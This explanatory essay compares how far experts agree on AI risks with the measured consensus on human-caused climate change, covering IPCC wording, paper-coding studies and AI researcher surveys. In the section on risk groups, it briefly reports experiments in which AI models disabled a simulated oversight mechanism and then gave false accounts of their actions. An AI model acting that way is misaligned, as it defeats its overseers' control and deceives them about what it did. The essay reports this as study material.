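# How Far AI Experts Agree on Which Risks Matter Most, Compared with Climate Science

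## What it means for experts to agree, and which claims about AI are in question

Scientific consensus is broad agreement among the relevant specialists on a stated claim, reached by examining shared evidence. Climate change is the best-known case. In 1988 the United Nations set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists review the research and report what is known, and governments have used its reports in climate negotiations ever since. People who make or contest policy on artificial intelligence (AI) now ask whether researchers agree about its dangers in the same way. They mostly mean general-purpose AI, systems such as chatbots that can write, program and answer questions across many subjects.

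In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited the warning when he proposed steps towards global governance of AI. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) object that he presented the statement as the uniform view of experts who are in fact deeply divided. Who is right depends on what counts as agreement and on which claims the experts are said to agree about.

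### What counts as a consensus

The AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, asks for general agreement among the experts in a field that rests on rigorous evidence built up over time. Evidence is rigorous, for him, when its methods are transparent, replicable and sound. He knew of no established process for reaching such agreement on AI policy and wanted NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, to start one. (He wrote before the UN formed its own scientific panel on AI.)

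Consensus does not require unanimity. A few scientists still deny that HIV causes AIDS, but doctors treat patients and universities teach students on the basis that it does. In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller gives the example of 100 people who each have a 95% chance of accepting a claim, independently of one another. The chance that all 100 accept it is about 0.6%, while the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%. If consensus required complete agreement, we would almost never find one, even on questions the evidence has settled.

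Counting individual answers can also suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. The sociologist Steve Fuller uses the term "accidental consensus" for cases where people give the same answer for private reasons, perhaps with different understandings of the question. His standard example is an opinion poll. Miller shares this worry and describes real scientific consensus as closer to a joint commitment, in which the members of a field agree to treat a claim as their common position and reason from it. The distinction matters for AI because most of what is known about expert opinion on it comes from surveys, which count individual answers.

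### When agreement is evidence of truth

Experts can agree for reasons that have little to do with being right. In 1956, leading American geneticists drafted a consensus report on the biological effects of atomic radiation that hid major disagreements among them about safe levels. They feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty. Miller's test is to ask what best explains an agreement. An outsider who cannot check the science may reason that so many specialists would be unlikely to agree unless they knew something. That inference fails when luck, a shared bias or a common interest explains the agreement just as well.

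Miller sets three conditions for trusting the inference, and a field can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Shared standards.** The experts must mean the same thing by their terms and accept the same kinds of evidence. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they all use the same mathematics, so their agreement on its predictions is genuine. The consensus document of the 1994 UN population conference in Cairo is a doubtful case, since on one scholar's account it held together because phrases such as "reproductive rights" stayed open to several readings.
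- **Independent lines of evidence.** Different methods must point to the same answer, and nobody may have pushed contrary findings aside. A pattern that appears under several types of microscope is unlikely to come from a flaw in one of them.
- **A diverse group.** Miller imagines that studies of several kinds all find passive smoking harmless, and that tobacco companies turn out to have funded every one. The evidence still converges, and a sensible reader stops trusting it. He therefore wants agreement to span people with different funders, backgrounds and interests.

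Philosophers disagree about the demand for diversity. Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* reports Jacob Stegenga's view that more rigorous methods of assessing evidence can serve the same purpose, and that too much diversity makes it harder to constrain individual judgement. The history of stomach ulcers supports Miller's side. For some thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused ulcers. A prominent researcher had seemed to refute the rival bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to live in, and drug companies profited from patented antacids that patients had to keep taking. These influences were independent of one another, and all favoured the acid theory. The consensus weakened only after Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium and cured himself with antibiotics.

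*Why Should We Trust Science?*, drawn from the historian of science Naomi Oreskes's 2019 book, gives two reasons for trusting scientists. First, they study the world for a living and have a record of success at it. Second, they check one another's work through peer review, at conferences, and when they try to build on published claims. Oreskes wants extra scrutiny when an interested party funds the work, and she warns scientists to be restrained in commenting on subjects outside their training. That warning applies to AI, where knowing how to train a model does not make someone an expert on employment or pathogens.

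Consensus is one of five supports for trust that Oreskes named in an interview with Jill Radsken, *Defending Science in a Post-fact Era*, along with diversity, method, evidence and values. Miller objects to an earlier account of hers, which rested on the quality of the evidence. He argues that if a minority held the better-supported theory, her reasoning would favour the minority, so the consensus itself would add no reason to believe anything. The objection is serious for ministers and voters, who look to the consensus because they cannot weigh the evidence themselves.

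Agreement among experts is evidence for a claim only if they can disagree safely. Soviet biologists endorsed Trofim Lysenko's theory of adaptation when refusing could get them sent to the Gulag, so their agreement was not evidence that the theory was true. The philosopher Helen Longino argues that a field also needs public places for criticism, and that its members must take that criticism into account.

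### Four kinds of claim

Experts can agree that a harm is happening and still disagree about how likely a worse one is, which harm deserves attention first, and what should be done about either.

| Kind of claim | Climate example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| A harm is occurring | Human emissions have warmed the planet | Criminals use AI for scams and fake intimate images |
| A future harm has a given likelihood | Warming will pass 2 °C this century on a stated path of emissions | People will lose control of AI systems and be unable to regain it |
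| One harm comes before another | Extreme heat is a more urgent problem than sea-level rise | AI-aided weapons are a more urgent problem than disinformation |
| Someone should act in a given way | Governments should hold warming well below 2 °C | Governments should regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computing |

The 97% agreement among climate scientists belongs in the top row, with claims that measurement can settle. Estimating a likelihood also requires a model or a judgement about the future. Rankings and recommendations depend on values too, since two people with identical forecasts may care differently about the old and the young, or about wealth and safety. The IPCC describes its work as relevant to policy but not prescriptive. The nearest equivalent for AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), also makes no specific policy recommendations. More than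 100 experts guided it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers.

Expert agreement about AI drops quickly further down the table. The *International AI Safety Report* treats criminal use as well documented, though there is little data on how common or severe it is. Experts disagree outright about how likely loss of control is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects published personal estimates of the probability of catastrophe, which range from effectively zero to 99.9%. Many give no time frame, and "doom" means extinction to some people and permanent loss of power to others, so the estimates do not all measure the same thing. They therefore do not meet Miller's condition of shared standards, regardless of the evidence behind them.

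Experts also disagree about which risks matter most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Its 272 participants could each name three top concerns from a list of 24 risks, and 26.8% of participants chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. Bommasani finds that researchers also disagree about rules for AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Some favour such rules, some think computation is a poor proxy for danger, and others would accept the rules only in combination with other measures.

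The sentence "there is a consensus on AI risk" has no definite meaning until the speaker names the claim that experts agree on. Writers use the word for different things. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) recommends what researchers should work on. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) applies the phrase "international expert consensus" to a statement from one series of expert dialogues, which warned that AI is lowering the level of expertise needed for biological misuse. That is a claim about a hazard, made by the participants in a meeting.

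### The main groups of risk

The *International AI Safety Report* sorts the risks into three groups. **Misuse** covers people deliberately using AI to do harm, through fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks or weapons. Criminals and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their cyber operations. The likelihood that AI will help people make biological weapons is uncertain. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make such weapons, and it is still hard to say how much the difficulty of obtaining materials would hinder them.

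**Malfunction** covers harm that nobody intended. In everyday cases, a system invents facts, writes faulty code or gives bad advice. The extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. This would require systems that are able to undermine oversight, tend to do so, and are used in a setting that gives them the chance. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report judged that existing systems lacked the ability. It also described laboratory experiments in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done.

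The third group, **social and economic harm**, covers the lost jobs, weaker skills and unhealthy reliance that come from wide use of AI, even where each system works as intended. Here even claims about the present can be in dispute. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect of AI on overall employment, while others found falling employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Both findings can be true, so whether economists agree that AI is destroying jobs depends on whose jobs are meant.

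The grouping reflects the 2026 edition's decision to focus on risks at the frontier of AI capability. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered. Those are among the harms some researchers would put first.

### The camps a newcomer will meet

Some researchers consider loss of control the most important AI risk. They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, and they fear an existential risk, which is human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award for work behind modern AI, signed the 2023 statement.

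Others put present harms first, such as discriminatory decisions, surveillance and the treatment of workers. They suspect that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from people whom AI is hurting now. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, is prominent among them. She and the philosopher Émile Torres have also attacked the optimists, arguing that the techno-utopian vision of AI comes less from science than from a political ideology with roots in eugenics.

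A third camp regards AI as a technology like others, important but gradual in its effects. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor popularised the label "normal technology" for this view. Economists who expect modest effects on employment make a similar argument, that firms take time to reorganise and new systems cost money to install.

The camps cannot be placed on a single scale because they answer different questions. Someone who sees AI as normal technology doubts that catastrophe is likely. Someone who puts present harms first may doubt it too, or may grant a real chance of catastrophe and still think that people already suffering harm have the stronger claim. Fisher and Severini instead distinguish "transformationalists", who expect AGI to remake society, from sceptics, who do not. This puts people who fear extinction on the same side as enthusiasts who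 expect abundance. Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

### Three mistakes to watch for

A survey starts from a list of people to invite, its sampling frame, and reports how many of them answered. An open letter has no such list, so its signatures can't show what share of the field agrees. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) asserts a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from AI is a significant threat, and supports this with the signatories of a 2023 open letter, the personal estimates of well-known figures, and a survey. The signatures and estimates show that serious people are worried. Only the survey is evidence about the field as a whole, and in it a large minority, 38% of respondents, saw at least a 10% chance of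 an extremely bad outcome.

Who answers a survey can affect the result more than what it asks. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at a Harvard event on the subject whether they agreed with the 2023 sentence. Of the 89 whose answers could be matched, 93% agreed before the event began. A national poll of voters had found 70% agreement with the same sentence, and a poll of Harvard undergraduates about 40%. The polls were taken at different times, which accounts for some of the gap, but people who attend an event on AI and extinction are also unlikely to represent any wider group.

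Not signing a statement is evidence of neither agreement nor dissent. Hundreds of people signed a statement in 2023, while more than 16,000 attended NeurIPS in person the following year. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, disliked the wording, had no opinion or never seen the text, and nobody can tell which. Silence is stronger evidence of agreement in a body like the IPCC, whose authors meet repeatedly to argue over the draft and, according to Bommasani, can have their dissent recorded.

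People sometimes substitute one kind of claim for another. The signatories of the 2023 statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority. Guterres said they had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity on par with the risk of nuclear war", which turned a recommendation into a claim about the size of the danger. A person could easily accept the recommendation and reject that claim, for instance by thinking extinction very unlikely but worth some effort to prevent. Sceptics err in the other direction when they treat the real dispute over loss of control as a reason to call AI's harms in general speculative, although frauds and cyberattacks involving AI are on record.

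## Measuring agreement in climate science

Two separate bodies of work show that climate scientists agree people have warmed the planet. The IPCC has published its conclusions every five to eight years since 1990. Other researchers have counted how many papers support the IPCC's conclusion and how many scientists accept it. The well-known figure of 97% comes from these counts.

### How the IPCC reached "unequivocal"

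To find the cause of a warming trend, scientists first use long records and climate models to estimate how much temperatures vary without outside influences. If the warming exceeds that variation, they compare its pattern with the patterns that different causes would produce. A brighter sun would warm the whole atmosphere, whereas greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it. Instruments have recorded both the warming below and the cooling above.

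In 1990, the IPCC's first report judged that the warming was still small enough for natural variation to explain. The title of an opinion article in The Hill, *How IPCC went from 'not proven' that we cause climate change*, refers to that finding. Each later report attributed warming to humans more firmly. The wordings below follow Carbon Brief's *IPCC*, a side-by-side comparison.

| Report | The IPCC's conclusion about the cause | What scientists had added since the last report |
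|---|---|---|
| 1995 | The "balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence" on climate | Studies that matched the geographical, seasonal and vertical pattern of warming to human emissions |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases "likely" caused most of the warming of the last 50 years | A longer temperature record, better estimates of natural variation, reconstructions of the past 1,000 years |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases "very likely" caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | Signs of human influence in the oceans, on separate continents and in extreme temperatures |
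| 2013 | Human influence was "extremely likely" the dominant cause | Signs of human influence in the water cycle, in shrinking snow and ice, and in sea level |
| 2021 | It is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | Still longer records, a stronger warming signal, better models and attribution methods |

Since 2001 the IPCC has used calibrated language, in which set terms stand for ranges of probability. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "extremely likely" at least 95%. The panel called its finding on the main cause of warming "likely" in 2001 and "extremely likely" in 2013, so the highest chance of error it allowed fell from about a third to a twentieth.

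Some of that confidence came from better science and some from continued warming, which by then stood out more clearly from natural variation. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, quotes the panel's own list of what had changed by 2021, which includes a stronger warming signal along with improved models and methods. According to the IPCC's *Human influence on the climate system* (2021), the 2013 finding already drew on rising greenhouse gas concentrations and the extra energy they trap, as well as on the warming itself.

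The IPCC used "unequivocal" and "extremely likely" for different claims, so the first is not simply a stronger version of the second. In 2007 it called the warming unequivocal but did not say the same of its cause, a distinction drawn in Axios' *IPCC's journey from "probable" to "unequivocal" on human-caused warming* (2021). In 2021 it applied the word to the cause, stating that human influence "has warmed" the planet, but that statement did not specify how much of the warming was due to people. The IPCC estimated the share separately, and its data page (IPCC, 2025) gives a best estimate that people caused all the warming between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019. The likely range for the human contribution is 0.8 to 1.3 °C, compared with about 1.1 °C of observed warming. The IPCC therefore finds it unequivocal that humans have warmed the planet, while its finding that they caused all the warming is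 a best estimate.

Paraphrases have overstated the panel's earlier findings too. Oreskes writes in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* that by 1995 the panel had found "strong scientific evidence" of human influence. The panel's own wording that year was much more hesitant.

### Counting papers

An expert panel could misstate the views of its field. IPCC reports go through rounds of review before governments approve the summary, and that process might remove dissent. To test this, Oreskes read the literature directly for a 2004 paper in *Science*.

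Oreskes's method, paper coding, starts with a database search for papers on a subject. Readers then sort each paper by the position its authors take, usually judging from the abstract. Oreskes sorted 928 abstracts published in refereed journals between 1993 and 2003 into six groups. Papers in three of the groups, 75% of the total, accepted human-caused climate change outright or by implication. The other 25% dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position. She found no paper that rejected the consensus.

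*Science* later corrected Oreskes's search term in *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005). She had searched for "global climate change", a narrower phrase than the "climate change" in her article. She had also assumed that anyone who studies the effects of climate change, or ways to limit it, accepts that humans are causing it, which critics said overstated the agreement.

Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*, repeated the exercise with a larger sample and a stricter rule. They searched papers from 1991 to 2011 for "global warming" and "global climate change" and found 11,944 abstracts. Volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate denial, rated each abstract on a seven-point scale, which ran from calling humans the primary cause of recent warming to putting the human share below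 half.

Two volunteers rated every abstract without seeing its authors, journal or date. They disagreed about its position in 33% of cases, and still in 16% after comparing their reasons, at which point a third person decided. The final counts were:

- 3,896 abstracts endorsed human-caused warming, in most cases without giving a figure;
- 7,930 took no position;
- 78 rejected it;
- 40 called the cause uncertain.

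Cook and colleagues excluded the 7,930 abstracts (66.4%) that took no position on human-caused warming. Of the remaining 4,014, they rated 3,896 (97.1%) as endorsing it, 78 as rejecting it and 40 as uncertain. The 97% is therefore a share of only the third of abstracts that took a position.

The share of papers counted as endorsements depends heavily on how raters treat papers that state no position. Cook and colleagues found 894 eligible papers in their collection from Oreskes's period and search term. They rated only 28% of these as endorsing, compared with Oreskes's 75%, because they didn't count research on the effects of climate change as an endorsement by itself. Neither study found any rejections, so the scarcity of open dissent doesn't depend on this choice.

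### What silence means

The same counts give three very different percentages, depending on the denominator, the group that the percentage is a share of.

| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What share of all abstracts endorse human-caused warming? | 3,896 of 11,944 | 32.6% |
| What share of abstracts with a stated view endorse it? | 3,896 of 4,014 | 97.1% |
| What share of all abstracts do not reject it? | 11,866 of 11,944 | 99.3% |

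All three figures are correct. Opponents of climate policy can quote the lowest as though two thirds of researchers doubted that humans are causing warming, but the abstracts in that group did not discuss the cause. Scientists rarely restate what their readers already accept. James Powell made this point in 2016 when he argued that the 97% figure was too low. Few geology papers affirm plate tectonics, he said, so Cook's method would fail to find a consensus even there. Cook's team replied that it would find one, because a paper on how colliding continents build mountains implicitly endorses the theory. Dana Nuccitelli, one of Cook's co-authors, gives a short account of the dispute in a Guardian article.

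Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, largely agreed with Powell. They searched for papers published since 2012, adding the broader search phrase "climate change", and found 88,125. They drew 3,000 at random and dropped 282 that were not about climate science. They judged that four of the remaining 2,718 rejected human-caused warming. Counting all the others as part of the consensus gives 99.85%. Leaving out papers that took no position, as Cook and colleagues had done, gives 99.53%.

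They also searched specifically for sceptical papers. They wrote software to find words that had been typical of the sceptical papers in the 2013 study, such as "cosmic" and "rays", scored all 88,125 papers on them, and read the 1,000 with the highest scores. They found 28 sceptical papers, one of which was already in the random sample. Most of the sceptical papers they found would not have appeared in a search limited to Cook's two phrases, so the 2013 study may have missed some.

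Lynas and colleagues reach their high figure by counting papers that take no position as agreeing. They rated 845 of the 2,718 papers (31%) as endorsing human-caused warming and 1,869 as taking no position. Critics call the reasoning circular because it assumes that a paradigm prevails in order to show that it does. They also suspect that sceptical authors tone down their abstracts to get past reviewers. To test this, they took 50 papers whose full text rejects a human cause and had two people rate the abstracts by Lynas's rules. The raters classed 54% as neutral or mildly supportive.

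This flaw in the method changes the result less than it may seem to. If abstracts in the random sample hide sceptical conclusions at the same rate, the four visibly sceptical papers would represent about nine, or 0.3% of the total. For the consensus to be weak, hundreds of the papers whose abstracts take no position would have to reject it, with almost no sign of rejection in any abstract.

A better check is to ask scientists to rate their own papers. Cook and colleagues wrote to 8,547 authors, and 1,200 (14%) replied. These scientists rated 2,142 of their papers on the full text, which moved many out of the group with no stated position. Endorsements rose from 791 to 1,342 and rejections from 12 to 39. The critics were right that the abstracts left out some dissent, but the abstracts also left out about twenty times as much agreement. Among papers with a position, 97.2% endorsed human-caused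 warming, almost exactly the share that the volunteers had found. The main weakness is the low response rate, since nobody knows how the other 86% would have rated their work.

### Richard Tol's criticism

In *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*, the economist Richard Tol criticized the 2013 study by Cook and colleagues. He argued that the sample was unrepresentative and full of irrelevant papers, that the ratings were of poor quality, and that Cook and colleagues had not released enough data for others to reproduce their main results. He also said they had mistaken "a trend in composition" for a trend in endorsement. If papers on cutting emissions became more common, and raters nearly always counted them as endorsements, the endorsement rate would rise even if no scientist changed their mind.

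Cook's team responded with a list of 24 errors they saw in Tol's paper. They pointed out that three studies using different methods had all found about 97% agreement. They also quoted Tol, who disputed how the consensus had been measured but had said he had "very little reason to doubt that the consensus is indeed correct".

Some of his points stand. The volunteer raters were campaigners who already accepted the conclusion, as Cook and colleagues acknowledged, and a paper on carbon capture is weak evidence about what caused past warming. But scientists' ratings of their own papers didn't depend on the volunteers, and they suggest that the volunteers undercounted endorsements. The trend is the weakest part of the study, which reported only a marginal rise over time. The reply about the three studies needs qualifying, because they measured different things in different groups and their matching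 figures of 97 per cent are partly a coincidence. All three found that open dissent among active climate researchers amounts to a few per cent at most.

### Asking the scientists

A survey avoids the problem of papers that take no position, because everyone who answers has to take one. The hard part is deciding whom to ask. Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, chose a broad group for the survey they published in 2009. They invited 10,257 Earth scientists at universities, state geological surveys and US federal laboratories, and 3,146 (30.7%) completed the survey.

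In a survey published in 2009, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman asked Earth scientists whether global temperatures had risen since before the 1800s and whether human activity was "a significant contributing factor". Of those who responded, 90% said temperatures had risen and 82% said human activity was a significant factor. Only about 5% of respondents were climate scientists. A group of 79 respondents named climate science as their field and had published more than half of their recent papers on climate change. Of the 77 in this group who answered the question about human activity, 75 (97.4%) said yes.

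The most quoted survey figure on climate change comes from 77 specialists. If they are treated as a random sample of all such specialists, the margin of error runs from about 91% to above 99%. That is still overwhelming agreement, but the sample is too small to distinguish, say, 95% from 98%.

A decade later, Doran repeated the survey with a larger team. For *Consensus revisited* (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021), they sent 10,929 invitations and received 2,780 responses. This time they checked expertise by counting the climate papers that self-described experts had published. They also asked the experts whether the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity, a stronger claim than in 2009. A Louisiana State University press release, *How has scientific agreement on the anthropogenic nature of climate change evolved*, gives the overall result.

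| Survey | Group | Size of group | Share accepting the human cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Economic geologists | 103 | 47% |
| 2009 | Meteorologists | 36 | 64% |
| 2009 | Everyone who took part | 3,146 | 82% |
| 2009 | Actively publishing climate specialists | 77 | 97.4% |
| 2021 | Everyone who answered the main question | 2,548 | 91.1% |
| 2021 | Confirmed climate experts | 153 | 98.7% |
| 2021 | Confirmed experts with at least 20 climate papers in 2015–2019 | Part of the 153 | 100% |

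In both surveys, agreement rises with expertise. The gap between specialists and other Earth scientists narrowed over the decade, mainly because the other scientists moved towards the view the specialists already held. The questions and samples differed, so the change from 82% to 91.1% is only a rough measure of that movement.

In *Expert credibility in climate change*, Anderegg, Prall and colleagues (2010) used public statements rather than a survey to sort 1,372 climate researchers into those convinced by the evidence for human-caused warming and those unconvinced. They then compared the two groups' publications and citations. Among the researchers who published most on climate, 97–98% were convinced, and the unconvinced had on average much less expertise and standing in the field. The Journalist's Resource, a research digest for reporters, notes that 908 of the 1,372 had published at least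 20 climate papers.

Critics objected to the sorting. The authors replied on RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, that only three of the 1,372 researchers were in both groups, two of them because they had signed statements they didn't support. That is a good defence of the sorting but not of the sample, since people who sign public statements are unusual.

Specialists might agree more because they know the evidence better, or because doubters leave the field or struggle to publish in it. Rankings by citations also favour whichever side is larger. None of the studies can separate these explanations. Doctors who specialised in stomach ulcers also agreed for decades, and they were wrong. The climate case is different because the IPCC's reports contain evidence from thermometers, ocean measurements, ice, satellites and basic physics that all points to the same cause. The surveys show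 that the people who know this evidence best find it convincing.

### How narrow the agreed claim is

When the IPCC called a claim "extremely likely" in 2013, it meant that the claim had at least a 95% probability of being true. The 97% from Cook and colleagues is a share of papers, not a probability, so it does not imply a 3% chance that the planet is warming for natural reasons. Even unanimous agreement does not imply certainty, since scientists could all agree that something has a 60% chance of happening.

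The 97% figure also measures agreement with a weaker claim than the IPCC's. An abstract counted as an endorsement even if it only referred to human-caused climate change as a fact. Only 19 of the 845 endorsing abstracts in Lynas's sample identified humans as the primary cause. Most of these papers support the claim that humans are warming the planet, without saying how much of the warming humans caused. The 2021 survey, which asked experts directly whether human activity is the main cause, and the IPCC's own assessment are better evidence for that stronger claim.

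These studies did not measure agreement on how much hotter the planet will get, where climate scientists still differ, or on how much damage the heat will do. They also did not measure agreement on what governments should do, a question Oreskes called "still open" in 2004. Lynas and colleagues rated abstracts only for their position on the cause of warming, yet concluded that their study helped to confirm that no scientific uncertainty remained about the "urgency and gravity" of cutting emissions. Many climate scientists would agree, but a count of papers about causes is not evidence for that conclusion.

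## Asking AI researchers how likely catastrophe is

Climate scientists who say that people have warmed the planet are judging a change that instruments have recorded. AI has never caused human extinction, so a researcher who puts the chance at 10% is stating how strongly they expect it, given the evidence and arguments they know, rather than how often it happens. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has collected such estimates since 2016 in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. In the 2023 round, 38% of the AI researchers surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

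### How the survey works

AI Impacts chooses whom to survey by where they have published. In 2016 and 2022 it invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to everyone who had recently published at the six venues and whose address it could find, around 20,000 people. This method avoids picking experts for their opinions. But publishing a machine learning paper doesn't show that someone knows much about pathogens, war or politics, all of which affect the chance of a catastrophe. The method also leaves out people who do not publish. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, the team thinks its latest survey under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less at the six venues than they used to.

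The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts paid people about $50 to answer, announced the survey in advance and sent several reminders. Grace's *FAQ* on AI Impacts' methods says the team had also tested the questions on people who talked through their answers aloud.

Each person receives a random selection of the questions, which keeps the survey to about 15 minutes. People who saw a standard question answered it 96% of the time on average. Some readers saw how few people had answered a given question on extinction and wrongly concluded that the rest had skipped it.

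In 2023 the extinction question had three versions, each asking for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One set no time limit, another specified human inability to control advanced AI systems as the cause, and the third covered only the next 100 years.

Nearly all respondents also answered a broader question about the long run. They were to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would one day exist, meaning that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, without human help. They divided 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The results below come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in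 order.

| Question in 2023 | People who answered | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General version | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Control version | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Century version | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

Some of these answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the question about losing control should have received lower numbers than the general one, but it received slightly higher ones. The gap between 47% and 51% is small enough to be due to chance. Naming a mechanism may also have raised the numbers by making the event easier to imagine.

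The answers to the long-run question are harder to excuse. Extinction is an extremely bad outcome, so an extremely bad outcome should be at least as likely as extinction. Yet the average answer was 9% for extremely bad outcomes and 16.2% for the general version of the extinction question, even though the people who answered the general version had also answered the long-run question. People probably give a lower number for the last of five outcomes when they divide 100% among them than when they write a number in a blank.

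### Four rounds since 2016

AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical, so the rounds are easier to compare with one another than with other surveys.

| Round | Venues | Answers | Response rate | Even chance that machines can do all tasks | Even chance that machines can do all occupations | Median for extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 5% (long-run question) |
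| Summer 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 5% (general version) |
| October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% (general version) |
| December 2024 | 6 | 2,052, of which 1,580 kept | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 10% (general version) |

AI Impacts published the December 2024 round only in September 2026. It sent 19,874 invitations and dropped 472 of the answers because they came from people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* confirms the number of respondents. The other figures for that round rest on Portfolio's report, though they fit with a chart from the survey that the commentator Hanania describes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

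The median doubled from 5% to 10%, which suggests a much sharper rise in alarm than the mean, which went from 16.2% to 18.3% for the same question. Across the three versions of the question, about 47% of respondents gave at least 10% in 2023, and 51% did in 2024. Because people like round numbers, many answers are exactly 5% or exactly 10%, so the median jumps from one to the other as soon as more than half of respondents give at least 10%. It took only about one researcher in twenty answering differently to double the median.

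Between 2022 and 2023, the average chance that respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave to an extremely bad long-run outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. AI Impacts added four venues in 2023, but that year's respondents from the original two, NeurIPS and ICML, gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

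Suppose five researchers answer 1%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.4%. If the highest answer changes from 60% to 90%, the mean rises to 22.4% and the median stays at 5%. No one can answer below zero, so when most answers are low, only the high ones can move the mean much.

Hanania reports that in the 2024 round, a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less, half gave 10% or less, and three quarters gave 25% or less. The mean for the three versions together was 18.2%. From these figures we can roughly estimate x, the average answer of the most worried quarter.

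- If everyone else answered as high as the quartiles allow, the four quarters averaged 1%, 10%, 25% and x. For the mean to be 18.2%, x must be about 37%.
- If everyone else answered as low as the quartiles allow, they averaged 0%, 1%, 10% and x, and x must be about 62%.

The most worried quarter of respondents put the chance of extinction or something like it at between one in three and two in three on average, and their answers account for at least half of the overall mean. The least worried quarter put it at 1% or less.

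The median better reflects what a typical respondent thinks. The mean is more useful to someone who must act without knowing which researchers are right, because a high estimate from a quarter of the field is a reason for caution even when the typical estimate is low. But the mean also depends on whether a few people answer 50% or 95%, and few of them can have a method for choosing between those numbers. It is best to report both the median and the mean, with the quartiles.

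Hanania concludes from the spread that the field "can't agree on anything". This is nearly true of the likelihood of catastrophe, but the same respondents agreed much more on other questions. In 2024, 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

### What it means that half give at least 10%

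A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% thinks there is a 90% chance that it will not happen. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good long-run outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Many AI researchers expect the technology to turn out well and also see a real possibility of disaster, so the same results can accurately support either a reassuring or an alarming headline.

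The question also covered more than extinction, since it included any equally severe and permanent loss of human power. But when the 2023 results came out, the news stories were variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, and that the share may be low, since some respondents wrote in other disasters when they had the chance.

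Researchers who think a catastrophe is possible do not necessarily want AI progress to slow. AI Impacts asked which speed of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. In 2023, 35% chose slower progress, and in 2024, after the median risk estimate had doubled, 34% did. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%, but another 34% wanted faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a more recent survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The difference could reflect a real shift after the events of 2026, or a different question put to different people.

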